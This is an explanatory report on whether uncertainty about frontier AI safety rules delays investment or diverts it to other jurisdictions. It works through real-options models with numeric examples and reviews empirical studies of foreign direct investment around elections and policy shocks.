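# Does uncertainty about safety regulation move frontier AI development between jurisdictions?

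## What is regulatory uncertainty, and how does it differ from strict regulation?

Regulatory uncertainty means that a firm does not know whether a rule will apply to it, what the rule will require, how officials will enforce it or how long it will last. Regulatory stringency is how much a rule demands or costs once it applies. Either can occur without the other, but people often confuse them when arguing about AI regulation. A company that warns that unsettled AI rules will send investment abroad may mean that it cannot plan around them, or that it expects them to be too strict. A government could address the first complaint by settling the rules, but it could address the second only by making them less strict.

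### Frontier AI and the rules that might govern it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the work of developing them. Few companies do this work. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) counted five to ten in the United States and put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Much of that money pays for compute, the chips and data centres that train and run the models. A training run is the long calculation that sets a model's internal numbers, and developers measure its size in arithmetic operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan's concerns include large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and systems that deceive the people training them.

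A jurisdiction is a territory with its own authority to make rules, such as a country, a US state or the European Union. Jurisdictions overlap, so a laboratory in San Francisco is subject to both California and federal law. Federal law can override state law (pre-emption). If the laboratory sells its model in Paris, it is also subject to EU law.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, sorts the duties that safety rules might place on a frontier AI laboratory into safety (keeping the risks to society tolerable), cybersecurity (preventing theft of the model) and transparency (giving regulators, other developers and users the information they need). Existing laws roughly follow this pattern. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires the provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents,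 and secure both the model and the hardware that holds it. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires advanced developers to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It also sets up incident reporting and extends protection for whistleblowers.

A limit on release goes further than any of these, because a developer whose model is blocked could lose the whole return on a training run, while a testing duty takes staff and some weeks. In September 2026, US Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

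Stringency is a matter of degree, and environmental economists have tried to measure it. The OECD's *How stringent are environmental policies?* describes an index that covers 40 countries and 13 policy instruments, from carbon taxes to emission standards. UNCTAD's *Environmental Policy Stringency Index* gives the index's definition of stringency, which is the explicit or implicit price that a policy puts on harmful behaviour. The same definition works for AI if the price includes evaluators' salaries, security spending, weeks of postponed sales and legal liability. Such a score doesn't measure predictability, so a country could reach the top of the scale with rules that every firm in it can forecast for a decade.

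### Five things a developer may not know

Uncertainty comes in several kinds, and a firm can face all of them at once.

A developer may not know whether a rule will pass. In 2024, California's legislature approved SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The governor vetoed it that September. The 2026 Senate draft poses the same problem on a larger scale. It would also override state AI laws, so whether it passes would determine which other rules a developer faces.

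A rule that has passed may still be unclear in what it requires. SB 1047 was to apply to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it is unclear how to count them. They ask whether the total includes the compute used to generate artificial training data, and whether the repeated part counts twice when a run crashes and restarts from a saved point. They also ask whether the law covers a model below the threshold if a model above it helped to invent the design. Different states might answer these questions differently, they add, so that one state's law would cover a model and its neighbour's would not. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) finds the same problem in the EU, where someone has to turn abstract duties into tests that an auditor can run. The paper argues that lawmakers cannot remove all of this uncertainty in advance and,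 within reasonable bounds, should not want to, because regulators and firms learn what a duty means by working it out in practice.

Courts may also strike a rule down. The AI company xAI asked a federal court to block a California law that makes developers disclose what went into their training data, and the court refused. By July 2026 the state was defending that ruling before an appeals court, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A developer may therefore reorganise its records to comply with a rule that is later struck down.

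Uncertainty can come from a law's enforcement as well as its text. Companies complain both about vague laws and about officials with wide discretion over whom to pursue. Columbia Law School's *Companies Dislike Uncertainty, Now We Know Why* describes work by the legal scholars Alex Raskolnikov and Scott Baker, who treat these as distinct problems and advise policymakers to focus on making the law clearer and its enforcement less prone to error. In frontier AI, developers may also be unsure whether a regulatory regime exists at all. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reported that a nonprofit watchdog sued in September 2026 for records of what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models. That is the plaintiff's description, but a developer could not find out what officials expect of it by reading a statute.

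Finally, a rule may not last. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft that two members of the US House released in June 2026. It would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. SB 53 looks like a law the draft would suspend. If so, a developer in California would have to plan for a state rule that applies now, may lapse, and may return three years later.

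In Chicago Booth Review's *What Is Policy Uncertainty?*, the economist Steven Davis distinguishes doubt about who will make the decisions, what they will decide, and what effect the decisions will have. The definition used here excludes the third kind. A developer could know exactly what a rule requires and still misjudge how it will affect its business, and clearer legal drafting would not prevent that.

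### The same expected cost with a different spread

Suppose one jurisdiction has a safety rule that will certainly cost a developer $10 million a year. In another, the legislature is equally likely to pass or reject a stricter bill, which would cost the developer $20 million a year if it passes and nothing if it fails. The expected cost in the second jurisdiction is ½ × $20 million + ½ × $0 = $10 million a year, the same as in the first, but the actual cost will be $10 million above or below that average.

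A firm that cared only about the average cost and had to invest today would be indifferent between the two jurisdictions. A firm that could not survive a cost of 20 would choose the certain rule. A firm indifferent to risk might also choose it if building in the second jurisdiction meant waiting for the vote, because there is value in postponing a costly investment until one knows more. If the certain cost rose to 12, the first jurisdiction would be stricter on average, but either of the last two firms might still prefer it.

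*Firms, Regulatory Uncertainty, and the Natural Environment* (Marcus, Aragon-Correa and Pinkse, 2011) summarises research on China's environmental rules in which companies welcomed strict rules as long as they removed uncertainty, and tighter enforcement did not keep companies out of the country. Many of them presumably wanted to enter the Chinese market anyway, so this is weaker evidence than it first appears that firms will accept strict regulation in exchange for certainty.

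The coin toss is also easier to plan for than real regulation, because the developer knows the odds. Marcus and colleagues distinguish four situations: the firm can make a single best forecast, it can assign probabilities to the outcomes, it can describe the outcomes but not assign probabilities to them, or it does not know what the outcomes are. The bills on frontier AI mostly belong to the third. A developer can describe how the Senate draft would affect it, but would struggle to defend any particular probability that the draft will become law.

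### Why the two are hard to tell apart

In the example, the spread changes while the average stays the same, but news about real rules seldom changes only the spread. In a jurisdiction where nobody has proposed any rules, a senator might announce a bill that would cost the developer 20. The table shows what happens as the bill goes from having no chance of passing to being certain to pass. The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how far the outcome typically falls from the average.

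| Chance that the bill passes | Expected cost | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 2 | 6 |
| 25% | 5 | 8.7 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 75% | 15 | 8.7 |
| 100% | 20 | 0 |

As the chance that a strict law will pass rises to 50%, its expected cost and the spread of possible costs both increase. If investment falls during those months, either uncertainty or strictness could explain it. Above 50%, the expected cost keeps rising while uncertainty about passage falls, reaching zero once the law passes. The months after passage are therefore more informative than the months before. If firms then start to spend, uncertainty was probably what held them back. If they cut investment further, the cost itself was probably the reason.

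Even that test rarely gives a clear answer, because a law's requirements can remain unclear after it takes effect. After the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, took effect, some companies shifted from radically new products to small improvements. Critics blame strict rules for this shift, but Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026) point out in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* that it may partly reflect confusion about how to comply.

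One way to separate the effects of uncertainty from those of bad news is to study outside shocks. Baker, Bloom and Terry (2020), in *Using Disasters to Estimate the Impact of Uncertainty*, used natural disasters, terrorist attacks and political upheavals to distinguish a worse average outcome from a wider spread of possible outcomes. They found that the wider spread does harm of its own in the short term. But they studied uncertainty in general, and regulation was only a part of it.

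Another way to separate uncertainty from strictness is to run an experiment. Dolls, Link and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Firms Invest Green?*, note that Europe's carbon price was low for years and then became both high and volatile, so its history does not show what either change would have done alone. They therefore gave 830 German manufacturers hypothetical green projects and randomly varied the expected carbon price and the range around it. Firms were about as willing to invest at a certain price of €50 a tonne as at an expected price of €175 with a range of 100 per cent either way. The experiment separates the two effects cleanly, but the projects were imaginary, and a higher carbon price made them more attractive, whereas a stricter AI safety rule would normally make a training run less attractive.

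Sinclair and Xie (2022), in *Sentiment and Uncertainty about Regulation*, scored 608,172 American newspaper articles from 1985 to 2021 for how negative their coverage of regulation was and, separately, how uncertain. Large and lasting falls in output and employment followed a worsening in tone, while little change, or only a brief one, followed a rise in uncertainty. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, by contrast, conclude from their literature review that uncertainty is far more disruptive to innovation than regulation itself. The two works look at different outcomes, and negative coverage is a rough proxy for strict regulation. Still, Sinclair and Xie compare strictness, roughly measured, with uncertainty in the same data, which most of the studies in the review did not do, and their result is a reason to doubt that uncertainty always has the larger effect.

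### What can move, and how

None of this research is directly about location. A firm that dislikes the rules in one place has several options, and only some of them involve moving anything abroad.

A developer can delay an investment, postponing it without changing its location. Diversion means placing a new investment in a different jurisdiction from the one where it would otherwise have gone. Relocation means moving existing people, equipment or the company's legal seat. A developer can also leave all its operations where they are and withhold a product from a market because of that market's rules.

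Delay and relocation are easy to confuse from outside, since a data centre that isn't built in Germany looks the same whether the firm is waiting or has built in Texas. Delay can be much more common. Clean Energy Wire's *Energy policy uncertainty delays some companies’ investments in Germany* (2017) reports a survey in which a German institute asked companies that year how energy policy had affected their plans. Because of energy policy, 9.1 per cent had postponed investment and 2.2 per cent planned to invest more abroad. Among firms with a turnover above €50 million, 36.2 per cent had postponed investment.

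Firms can also respond to uncertainty without moving work to another jurisdiction. Marcus and colleagues describe companies that choose projects able to survive any rule, make a large bet with a fallback, or try to shape the rule. This last response complicates the evidence on AI, because warning that investment will leave is an easy and obvious way to influence a legislature, whether or not the firm plans to leave.

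A frontier developer can also move some parts of its business without moving others. Its data centres are the hardest to move once built, but it can use someone else's data centre in another country for its next training run without relocating its researchers. It can relocate staff without moving hardware, move its legal seat on paper, or stop selling in one market while continuing everywhere else.

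The legal effect of a move depends on which part of the business moves. The EU's Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market and excludes research and development before that point, according to the IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals. On that reading, a company would escape none of the Act's obligations by moving a training run from France to Texas if it kept selling the model in France. It might escape many of them if it stopped selling in the EU, even if it kept its French laboratory.

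### The claim in three links

The worry about uncertain safety rules, in its full form, is a chain:

1. Uncertainty about the rules, as distinct from their strictness, changes where developers do frontier work.
2. The place that gains the work has weaker oversight.
3. The law of the place that loses the work no longer reaches it.

Uncertainty weakens oversight by moving development only if all three links hold. Delay alone does not establish the first link, and neither does a firm's move to escape a cost it can foresee exactly.

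Companies tend to assert the first two links together. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the case for light rules, cites OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage", or choosing a location for its lighter rules, will drive AI development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight. It also cites OpenAI's submission to a British consultation on copyright, which said companies make strategic decisions about where to train models. Copyright is not a safety rule, and the warning about arbitrage is a complaint about strictness at least as much as about uncertainty. The paper adds that "regulatory clarity", which investors are supposed to want, is often a euphemism for minimal oversight. Where that is so, the first link fails as stated, because a clear but demanding rule would not bring the investment back.

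The third link depends on how a law defines its scope. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how firms might sidestep the EU's AI Act, quotes a recital that extends the Act to providers in other countries when they intend their systems' output to be used in the Union. The drafters gave preventing circumvention as a reason. The study also shows how a firm might contest this. If a person abroad reads the system's output and then makes the final decision, the firm can argue that Europe receives a human judgement rather than the system's output.

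## Why would unsettled rules delay an investment or send it elsewhere?

Economists have a good explanation of why uncertainty makes firms postpone investment. The same theory gives much less reason to expect firms to invest abroad instead, as the worry about AI safety rules assumes they will.

### Why a firm would wait

Irreversible investment is spending that a firm cannot fully recover if conditions turn out badly. If useful news is coming, postponing such spending has value because the firm can learn more before committing money it may not get back. Economists call this the value of waiting, or a real option, because the firm has the right to invest but no obligation to, like someone who holds an option to buy a share.

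Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build. It will be worth 130 if the government adopts a light safety rule and 90 if it adopts a heavy one, and the odds are even. The government will decide in a year, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. The average value is 110, so a firm that builds now can expect to gain 10. If it waits, it will build only under the light rule, which gives it an even chance of gaining 30 a year from now. That chance is worth 0.5 × 30 / 1.1 = 13.6 today, which is more than 10, so the firm waits even though building now is profitable on average.

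If the government instead settles the rule today at a level that makes the centre worth 110, building now is worth 10 and building in a year is worth 10 / 1.1 = 9.1, so the firm builds now. The centre's average value is the same as before, which means the firm was waiting only because of the spread in possible values.

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980; journal version 1983) reduced the decision to one comparison. A firm should invest now if delay would cost it more than the probability that it will regret investing times the size of the loss if it does. In the example, the firm would regret building half the time and lose 10 when it did, so waiting saves it 5 on average. Waiting also postpones an expected gain of 15 by a year, which costs 1.4, so waiting beats building now by 3.6.

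Only possible bad news makes waiting worthwhile, because a firm that builds now and then gets the light rule has nothing to regret. The economist Maoz credits this "bad news principle" to Bernanke. Suppose the two possible values in the example were 118 and 102 instead of 130 and 90. The average would still be 110 and the firm still wouldn't know which rule it would face, but it would build at once because it would make money under either.

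Uncertainty about a rule should delay an AI investment only if some version of the rule would make the developer regret investing. A developer that is unsure how much of its safety framework it must publish has little reason to delay building a data centre. But the power to block a model's release can delay investment even if the government is unlikely to use it. Suppose a training run costs 100 and produces a model worth 150, but there is a one in ten chance that the government will block the model and make it worthless. The developer waits, because waiting a year to find out avoids an expected loss of 10 and gives up about 4 in interest.

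Uncertainty can delay an investment even if the firm doesn't dislike risk, and Bernanke's result holds even for an investor who likes it. But the news must arrive fairly soon, because a firm has no reason to wait if the uncertainty won't be resolved. On this theory, a bill with a scheduled vote should cause more waiting than a rule that might change at any time, though companies often complain about rules that are constantly changing.

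### How much difference waiting makes

The value of waiting can be large. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will permanently change to either $150 or $50. Building now is worth $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. The factory is worth $1,100 on average, yet the firm should build now only if the factory costs less than $642. Pindyck notes that uncertainty about government policy would have the same effect. His 1994 textbook with Avinash Dixit, *Investment under Uncertainty*, develops the approach at length.

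Real projects don't usually face a single coin toss. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, whose journal version appeared in 1986, let the value of a project wander at random and asked how high it should climb before the firm invests. They found that, for reasonable figures, a firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. In Pindyck's version of their model, the firm invests when the value reaches β / (β − 1) times the cost, where

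β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ² )

Here r is the interest rate, σ is the yearly volatility of the project's value, and δ is the yearly cost of delay as a share of that value. The cost of delay might be lost income or the advance of competitors. With an interest rate of 4 per cent, the formula gives these multiples:

| Yearly cost of delay | Volatility of 20% | Volatility of 30% |
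|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.00 | 2.76 |
| 8% | 1.39 | 1.78 |
| 20% | 1.12 | 1.27 |

More uncertainty makes the firm require a higher return before it invests, but a high cost of delay removes most of this effect. If delay costs 20 per cent a year, the firm will invest for a fairly small margin. The model assumes that the uncertainty never ends, so it fits shifting demand better than a vote in a legislature.

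Stokey (2016), in *Wait-and-see*, modelled a situation closer to a vote, in which a single tax change takes effect on a known date but firms don't yet know the new rate. Under this uncertainty, firms always stop investing for some period before the change. In her numerical example, a 25 per cent tax will either fall to 15 per cent or rise to 35 per cent in six months, with a fall slightly more likely. The firm stops investing for the whole six months, then works through its stored projects in a burst whether the tax rises or falls, though the burst is larger if it falls.

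If unsettled rules only delay investment, spending should rise above its usual level for a time once the rules are settled, as the postponed projects go ahead. If it doesn't, the rule may have made those projects too costly, or they may have moved abroad for good.

Stokey also considers a change that might come at any time, and finds that firms don't store up projects at all if it is unlikely enough to come soon. This agrees with Bernanke's point about uncertainty that won't be resolved.

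### Adding a site abroad

Suppose the firm could also build the same data centre in another country for 100. The rules there are settled, and the centre would be worth 112. The firm will build only one. The table shows what each choice is worth today, first if waiting costs only interest and then if a year's delay also cuts every value by 20 per cent.

| Home rule | Cost of a year's delay | Build at home now | Build abroad now | Wait a year |
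|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled (110) | Interest only | 10 | 12 | 10.9 |
| Unsettled (130 or 90) | Interest only | 10 | 12 | 19.1 |
| Settled (110) | Interest and 20% | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| Unsettled (130 or 90) | Interest and 20% | 10 | 12 | 1.8 |

Under the settled home rule, the firm goes abroad, where it gains 12 instead of 10. Under the unsettled rule, it waits. If the rule turns out to be light, it builds at home and gains 30, and if the rule is heavy, it goes abroad and gains 12, so waiting is worth (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 12) / 1.1 = 19.1. Contrary to what companies usually warn, the uncertainty gives the home country an even chance of getting a data centre it would otherwise have lost.

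With these numbers, the firm stops waiting once a year's delay costs more than about 6.5 per cent of the value. If it costs 20 per cent, the home site under a light rule is worth 104, and every other site is worth less than it costs. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 4 / 1.1 = 1.8, and the firm builds abroad immediately. The firm would have gone abroad under the settled rule too, but an outside observer who saw unsettled rules at home and a new data centre abroad might well conclude that the first had caused the second.

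So the spread of possible outcomes alone can lead a risk-neutral firm, which cares only about the average outcome, to delay an investment but not to send it elsewhere. The firm waits if it can, and otherwise compares the averages, which the spread doesn't change.

If the foreign site is worth a little less than the home site's average, say 108, the settled rule would keep the data centre at home. Under the unsettled rule, if delay costs little, the firm waits and goes abroad only if the rule turns out to be heavy, which happens half the time. Uncertainty therefore puts the home country at risk of losing the data centre, but if the firm leaves, it does so because of the heavy rule's cost.

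The example also assumes that the home rule applies only to sites at home. A rule that applies to models sold in the home market, such as the EU's AI Act, would also change the value of the foreign site.

### What would tip the choice abroad

A firm that dislikes risk could behave differently. Suppose the foreign site is worth 108 and delay is too expensive to consider. A risk-neutral firm builds at home, where it expects to gain 10 rather than 8. But if managers or lenders mark the home site down by 3 because its rules are unsettled, the gain there falls to 7 in their eyes, and the firm builds abroad. It would have built at home under the settled rule, so uncertainty has diverted the investment.

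The premium changes the firm's choice only if the two sites are close in value. The same premium of 3 would not move the firm if the foreign site were worth 105. There may also be no premium. In Pindyck's factory example, investors can spread the risk across many other holdings, so they don't ask for extra compensation. A large shareholder might treat the risk from one country's AI rule the same way, but a bank that has lent against a single data centre probably would not.

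A shortage of funds could also send an investment abroad. Suppose the firm can afford only one data centre a year, waiting costs only interest, and it eventually wants to build both at home and at the foreign site worth 108. Under the settled rule, it builds at home this year and abroad next year, which is worth 10 + 8 / 1.1 = 17.3. Under the unsettled rule, it does better by building abroad now and waiting to learn what the home rule will be, which is worth 8 + 13.6 = 21.6. This year's money goes abroad because the firm has postponed the home project, and if the rule turns out to be heavy, the firm never builds at home. A shortage of chips or engineers could have the same effect.

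The most familiar argument for diversion is that uncertainty raises the expected cost of investing. Rodrik's *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries*, a 1989 working paper published as a journal article in 1991, models an investor deciding whether to bring capital home after a government has improved its policies. The investor fears that the government will reverse the reform, and moving capital in or out costs money. The domestic return must therefore be high enough to match the foreign return, cover the cost of entry, and compensate for the yearly chance of a reversal multiplied by the combined cost of entry and exit.

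If entry and exit together cost three-quarters of the capital, a 10 per cent chance that a reform will be reversed cancels out 7.5 percentage points of return, and a 20 per cent chance cancels out 15. Rodrik calls this a "hefty tax on investment", and it affects even investors who don't mind risk. But the reform in his model may collapse and cannot improve, so much of that tax reflects a higher expected cost rather than a wider spread of possible outcomes. The same applies when a strict bill becomes more likely to pass.

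His model still implies that a reform that raises the yearly return by 10 percentage points makes investment less attractive if the reform has more than a 13.3 per cent chance of collapsing each year. A government that wants to attract AI companies could therefore draw more investment with a stable, moderately strict rule than with a light one that companies expect the next government to repeal.

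### When uncertainty speeds investment up

A firm can sometimes escape a possible rule by acting before it takes effect. Feed-in tariffs, a well-studied case, are long-term contracts that guarantee renewable energy producers a price, or a premium over the market price. Governments often make the terms less generous for new projects, but a producer that has already signed may keep the old ones.

*Feed-in Tariffs with Minimum Price Guarantees and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Barbosa, Ferrão and colleagues, 2018) models an investor who can sign now or wait for higher electricity prices, knowing that the government may lower the guaranteed price in the meantime. A larger or more likely cut makes the investor sign sooner. More volatile electricity prices make the investor wait, as volatility usually does. *Feed-in Tariff Contract Schemes and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Barbosa, Nunes and colleagues)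 extends the model to four kinds of tariff. In all four, a more likely cut lowers the electricity price at which investing is worthwhile.

The result depends on the cut not affecting contracts investors have already signed. Both papers discuss earlier work by Boomsma and Linnerud, who found that the threat of ending a subsidy speeds up investment if existing projects keep their terms, and slows it if the change applies to them too.

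In the data centre example, a law that exempted any centre already under construction would make building at home now worth 30 for certain, which is better than waiting or building at a foreign site worth 112. Developers could therefore rush to build at home while the rules were still unsettled. The exemption would also leave the newest facilities outside the rule, which would be a drawback if the rule is a good one.

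Rivals can also make a firm less willing to wait. In Stokey's model, a firm pauses only if it has the project to itself, or nearly so. If several firms could take up the same project at once, each would race to be first and none would wait. McDonald and Siegel consider a milder case, in which a competitor might suddenly make the project worthless, and show that this risk acts like a higher interest rate. In the original example, with no foreign site, the firm builds immediately if the chance that a rival will take the project during the year exceeds about 27 per cent.

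If a firm cannot wait, settling the rule early may reduce investment in projects that look worthwhile on average and increase it in those that don't. Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang (2023) illustrate this in *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity*, a study mainly of American power plants, with an oil company that must decide now whether to drill. Oil sells for $50 a barrel, but there is an even chance that an environmental policy will raise the price to $70. If drilling costs $55 a barrel, the company drills because the average price is $60, but had it known the outcome first, it would have drilled only half the time. If drilling costs $65, the company doesn't drill, but it would have done so half the time had it known the outcome first.

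### Which case fits AI

None of these models is about AI, and the answer probably differs between the parts of a developer's business.

Delaying a training run is likely to be expensive for a developer. McDonald and Siegel describe an "unprotected innovator", typically in high technology, whose profits last only until competitors copy the product or overtake it. A frontier developer is much like this. It could lose most of a new model's value by waiting a year for a legislature, so it has reason to train now and choose between jurisdictions by comparing the average outcome it expects in each. Stokey suggests looking for delay in industries with highly differentiated products, but rival frontier models are often fairly close substitutes.

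The fast ageing of AI chips is a weaker argument against waiting than people often suggest. Ageing hurts a firm that has bought chips and can't use them, but a firm that hasn't ordered any can buy better ones next year. Bernanke mentions this choice between buying today's computer and waiting for a cheaper and better one. In the case where the firm went abroad at once, a year's delay cut every value by 20 per cent while the cost of building stayed at 100. If the cost also falls to 80, waiting is worth (0.5 × 24 + 0.5 × 9.6) / 1.1 = 15.3, and the firm waits after all. Delay hurts the firm through the loss of customers and of a lead over competitors.

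Money spent on chips is also easier to recover than money spent on most industrial equipment. McDonald and Siegel point out that waiting has no value if a firm can always get its money back. Pindyck notes, however, that even new computers resell for well below their purchase price. He also notes that a steel plant is hard to sell at a good price when demand for steel has fallen, because any buyer would face the same weak market. But if one country adopts an unwelcome safety rule, a buyer elsewhere doesn't have to follow it, so the chips should hold more of their value than they would in a general slump in AI. The owner could also keep the chips where they are and use them for work the rule doesn't cover.

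Even so, a firm that loses little by waiting would build at once only if it could recover nearly all of its investment. In the original example, it would have to be able to recover about 97 of its 100 under the heavy rule. If the firm would lose a lot by waiting, it builds at once even if it can recover nothing.

Buildings and power connections come closest to the textbook case of an investment worth delaying. They last for many years, they can't be shipped abroad, and a firm that controls a site can often hold it without starting work. If unsettled safety rules do delay AI investment, they are more likely to delay construction than training runs. The delay should also be limited to sites whose value depends on the local rule. A data centre that could switch to ordinary cloud computing would lose much less under a heavy rule for frontier models, so its owner would have less reason to wait.

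## What happens to cross-border investment when policy becomes uncertain?

Foreign direct investment (FDI) is a firm's investment in operations it owns or controls in another country. Most studies find that a country receives less FDI when policy becomes uncertain, which fits the theory that firms wait to invest. Only a few studies show where the money goes instead, and those cover mines and multinational companies in general rather than AI.

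### How economists measure policy uncertainty

Researchers can't observe policy uncertainty directly, so they use stand-ins. The best known is an index by the economists Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis, which rises when newspapers write more about uncertain economic policy. In *Foreign Direct Investment under Uncertainty*, Chinn, Jardet and Jude (2022) had data from this index for only 22 countries, most of them rich, so they relied mainly on the World Uncertainty Index, which is calculated from reports on 143 countries by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm.

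Both indices pick up bad news as well as uncertainty. Journalists and analysts write more about uncertainty in a recession, when firms would invest less anyway. News of a possible tax rise, like the senator's bill in the earlier example, increases the expected cost as well as the uncertainty. The indices also often disagree. Chinn and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.44 between them for individual countries, where 1 would mean that they always moved together.

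Elections avoid part of this problem. In many countries the law fixes their dates, so a recession can't trigger one, and nobody knows which policies will follow until the votes are counted. But an election date doesn't show how much uncertainty rose, and a researcher who uses it has to treat all the time between elections as equally uncertain. An election can also change the policy that firms expect. If the governing party would keep the rules as they are and its rival would tighten them, firms should expect stricter rules on average than they have now, even when the race is tied.

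A well-known case in trade shows how easily a change in expected policy can be mistaken for a change in uncertainty. American imports from China nearly quadrupled in the seven years after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, although American tariffs on them barely changed. Many economists credited the end of uncertainty about whether the United States would replace China's normal tariffs with punitive ones. But *Credibility is Trade Policy* (Steinberg 2026) reports an estimate that the chance of punitive tariffs had already fallen from about 60 per cent shortly after 1980 to under 10 per cent by the late 1990s. If importers saw only two possible outcomes, normal or punitive tariffs, a fall from 60 to 10 per cent cut the tariff increase they expected by five-sixths, but cut its standard deviation by only about two-fifths. Much of the effect credited to lower uncertainty therefore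 probably came from lower expected tariffs.

Takeovers that need a government's approval offer a more direct measure. Walter (2026), in *Regulatory Delay, Uncertainty, and the Cost of Foreign Investment Screening*, examined foreign bids for Australian companies and found that the target's shares gained an extra 2.9 per cent when the government approved the deal, about a fifth of what shareholders stood to gain from the takeover. Governments block few such deals, so Walter interprets the rise as the value of resolving the uncertainty. But approval also removes the remaining chance of refusal, so part of the gain reflects a better average outcome.

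### Investment before and after elections

Julio and Yook (2013), in *Policy Uncertainty, Irreversibility, and Cross-Border Flows of Capital*, compared the money that American companies sent to their foreign affiliates each quarter from 1994 to mid-2010 with the dates of 184 national elections. In the quarter before a country voted, foreign direct investment from the United States was about 12 per cent below its usual rate. Their earlier work found that domestic investment fell by only 4.8 per cent before elections, so foreign investors seem to be more sensitive.

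A government that can choose its election date might time the vote according to the state of the economy, which would distort the comparison. Julio and Yook therefore repeated the test in countries where the law fixes the date, and still found a 9.5 per cent fall in investment. The fall was largest when the vote was close and negligible when one side won easily.

Foreign purchases of shares and bonds, which investors can sell again quickly, didn't change significantly around elections. They should have fallen too if elections merely coincided with poor economic conditions. Only investment that is hard to reverse fell, as the value of waiting would predict. This is probably the best evidence that uncertainty itself discourages foreign investors. But investors may also have expected stricter rules, which would matter less to those who could sell before the rules took effect.

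In the journal version, Julio and Yook (2016) found that FDI rose again after the election. This suggests that companies delayed investment more than they diverted it, though a return to the usual level would not by itself replace the investment lost beforehand. They also found much smaller swings in countries with good institutions, so frontier AI companies choosing between, say, Britain and Canada might react less than the average of 12 per cent suggests. However, the earlier version found no significant difference between rich and poor countries, which gives some reason for caution.

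### When firms invest elsewhere

Mining companies seem to shift some of their investment abroad when policy at home becomes uncertain. Sarkar (2021), in *Policy Uncertainty, Multinational Firms, and Reallocation*, found that when a newspaper-based index of policy uncertainty in a company's home country doubled, the foreign share of its capital spending rose by 10 percentage points. Its total spending hardly changed. Mines rarely supply one another, so a company can cut back at one without disrupting supplies to another. A shift in spending is therefore more likely to reflect a choice about where to invest.

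Sarkar compared companies from different home countries operating in the same foreign country, because a mining boom in Australia, for example, might attract Canadian money when Canadian policy happened to be uncertain. Companies whose home country's uncertainty index doubled spent about 23 per cent more in that foreign country. But the index rises by only about 25 per cent in an election year, which would correspond to about 6 per cent more foreign spending.

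Sarkar also tried to separate uncertainty from pessimism. The effect was the same in optimistic and pessimistic periods, and it appeared before close elections but not before one-sided ones. It faded as soon as the result was known. This suggests that companies stopped diverting new money abroad, but not that they brought back what they had already spent there.

The shift was stronger among companies that were short of funds, as in the earlier example of a firm that can afford only one data centre a year. A company with enough money for every worthwhile project would already have built the foreign data centre. The finding could apply to AI developers that have more sites than chips to fill them. But unlike a mine abroad, a model trained abroad may still fall under the home country's rules if the developer sells it at home.

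Julio and Yook found that American companies invested less abroad before American elections too, as if uncertainty at home made them hold back everywhere. This appears to contradict Sarkar. But their period included only four US presidential elections, and they studied only investment from the United States, so they had no companies from elsewhere to compare. Sarkar's comparison is stronger on this point, at least for mining.

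Other studies look at how companies choose between foreign countries. *Multinational investment activity under policy uncertainty in host and competing countries* (Kim and Lee, 2026) examined American companies' greenfield investment, which means building new facilities rather than buying existing ones, from 2003 to 2021. Companies invested less in a country when its own policy was uncertain, and more when policy in competing countries was uncertain. From about 2015, uncertainty in competing countries had the larger influence. *Policy uncertainty, derivatives use, and firm-level FDI* (Nguyen, Kim and Papanastassiou, 2018) likewise found that investment depends on the difference in uncertainty between a firm's home country and the host.

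If companies respond to relative uncertainty, a government with unsettled AI rules may lose little investment as long as its competitors' rules are just as unsettled. It could also lose investment without changing its own rules, if another country settles theirs. But both studies use the newspaper index, which covers economic policy as a whole. Investors might respond differently to uncertainty about one AI law than to uncertainty about a country's taxes, trade and public spending.

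Chinn and colleagues found much less evidence of diversion. They studied 129 countries from 1995 to 2019 and included both each country's own uncertainty and global uncertainty. Global uncertainty reduced FDI, but a country's own uncertainty usually had no statistically significant effect, except in some tests on emerging economies. They estimate that if global uncertainty had stayed at its 2014 level for the next five years, FDI would have been higher by about 1.5 per cent of GDP in advanced economies and 1 per cent in emerging ones.

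No company can escape global uncertainty by choosing another country, so this result suggests that companies delay or cancel investment. However, the global index gives large economies more weight, and its correlation with the index for the United States alone is 0.91. The global uncertainty that Chinn and colleagues describe may therefore be largely uncertainty about the United States, where much frontier AI development takes place.

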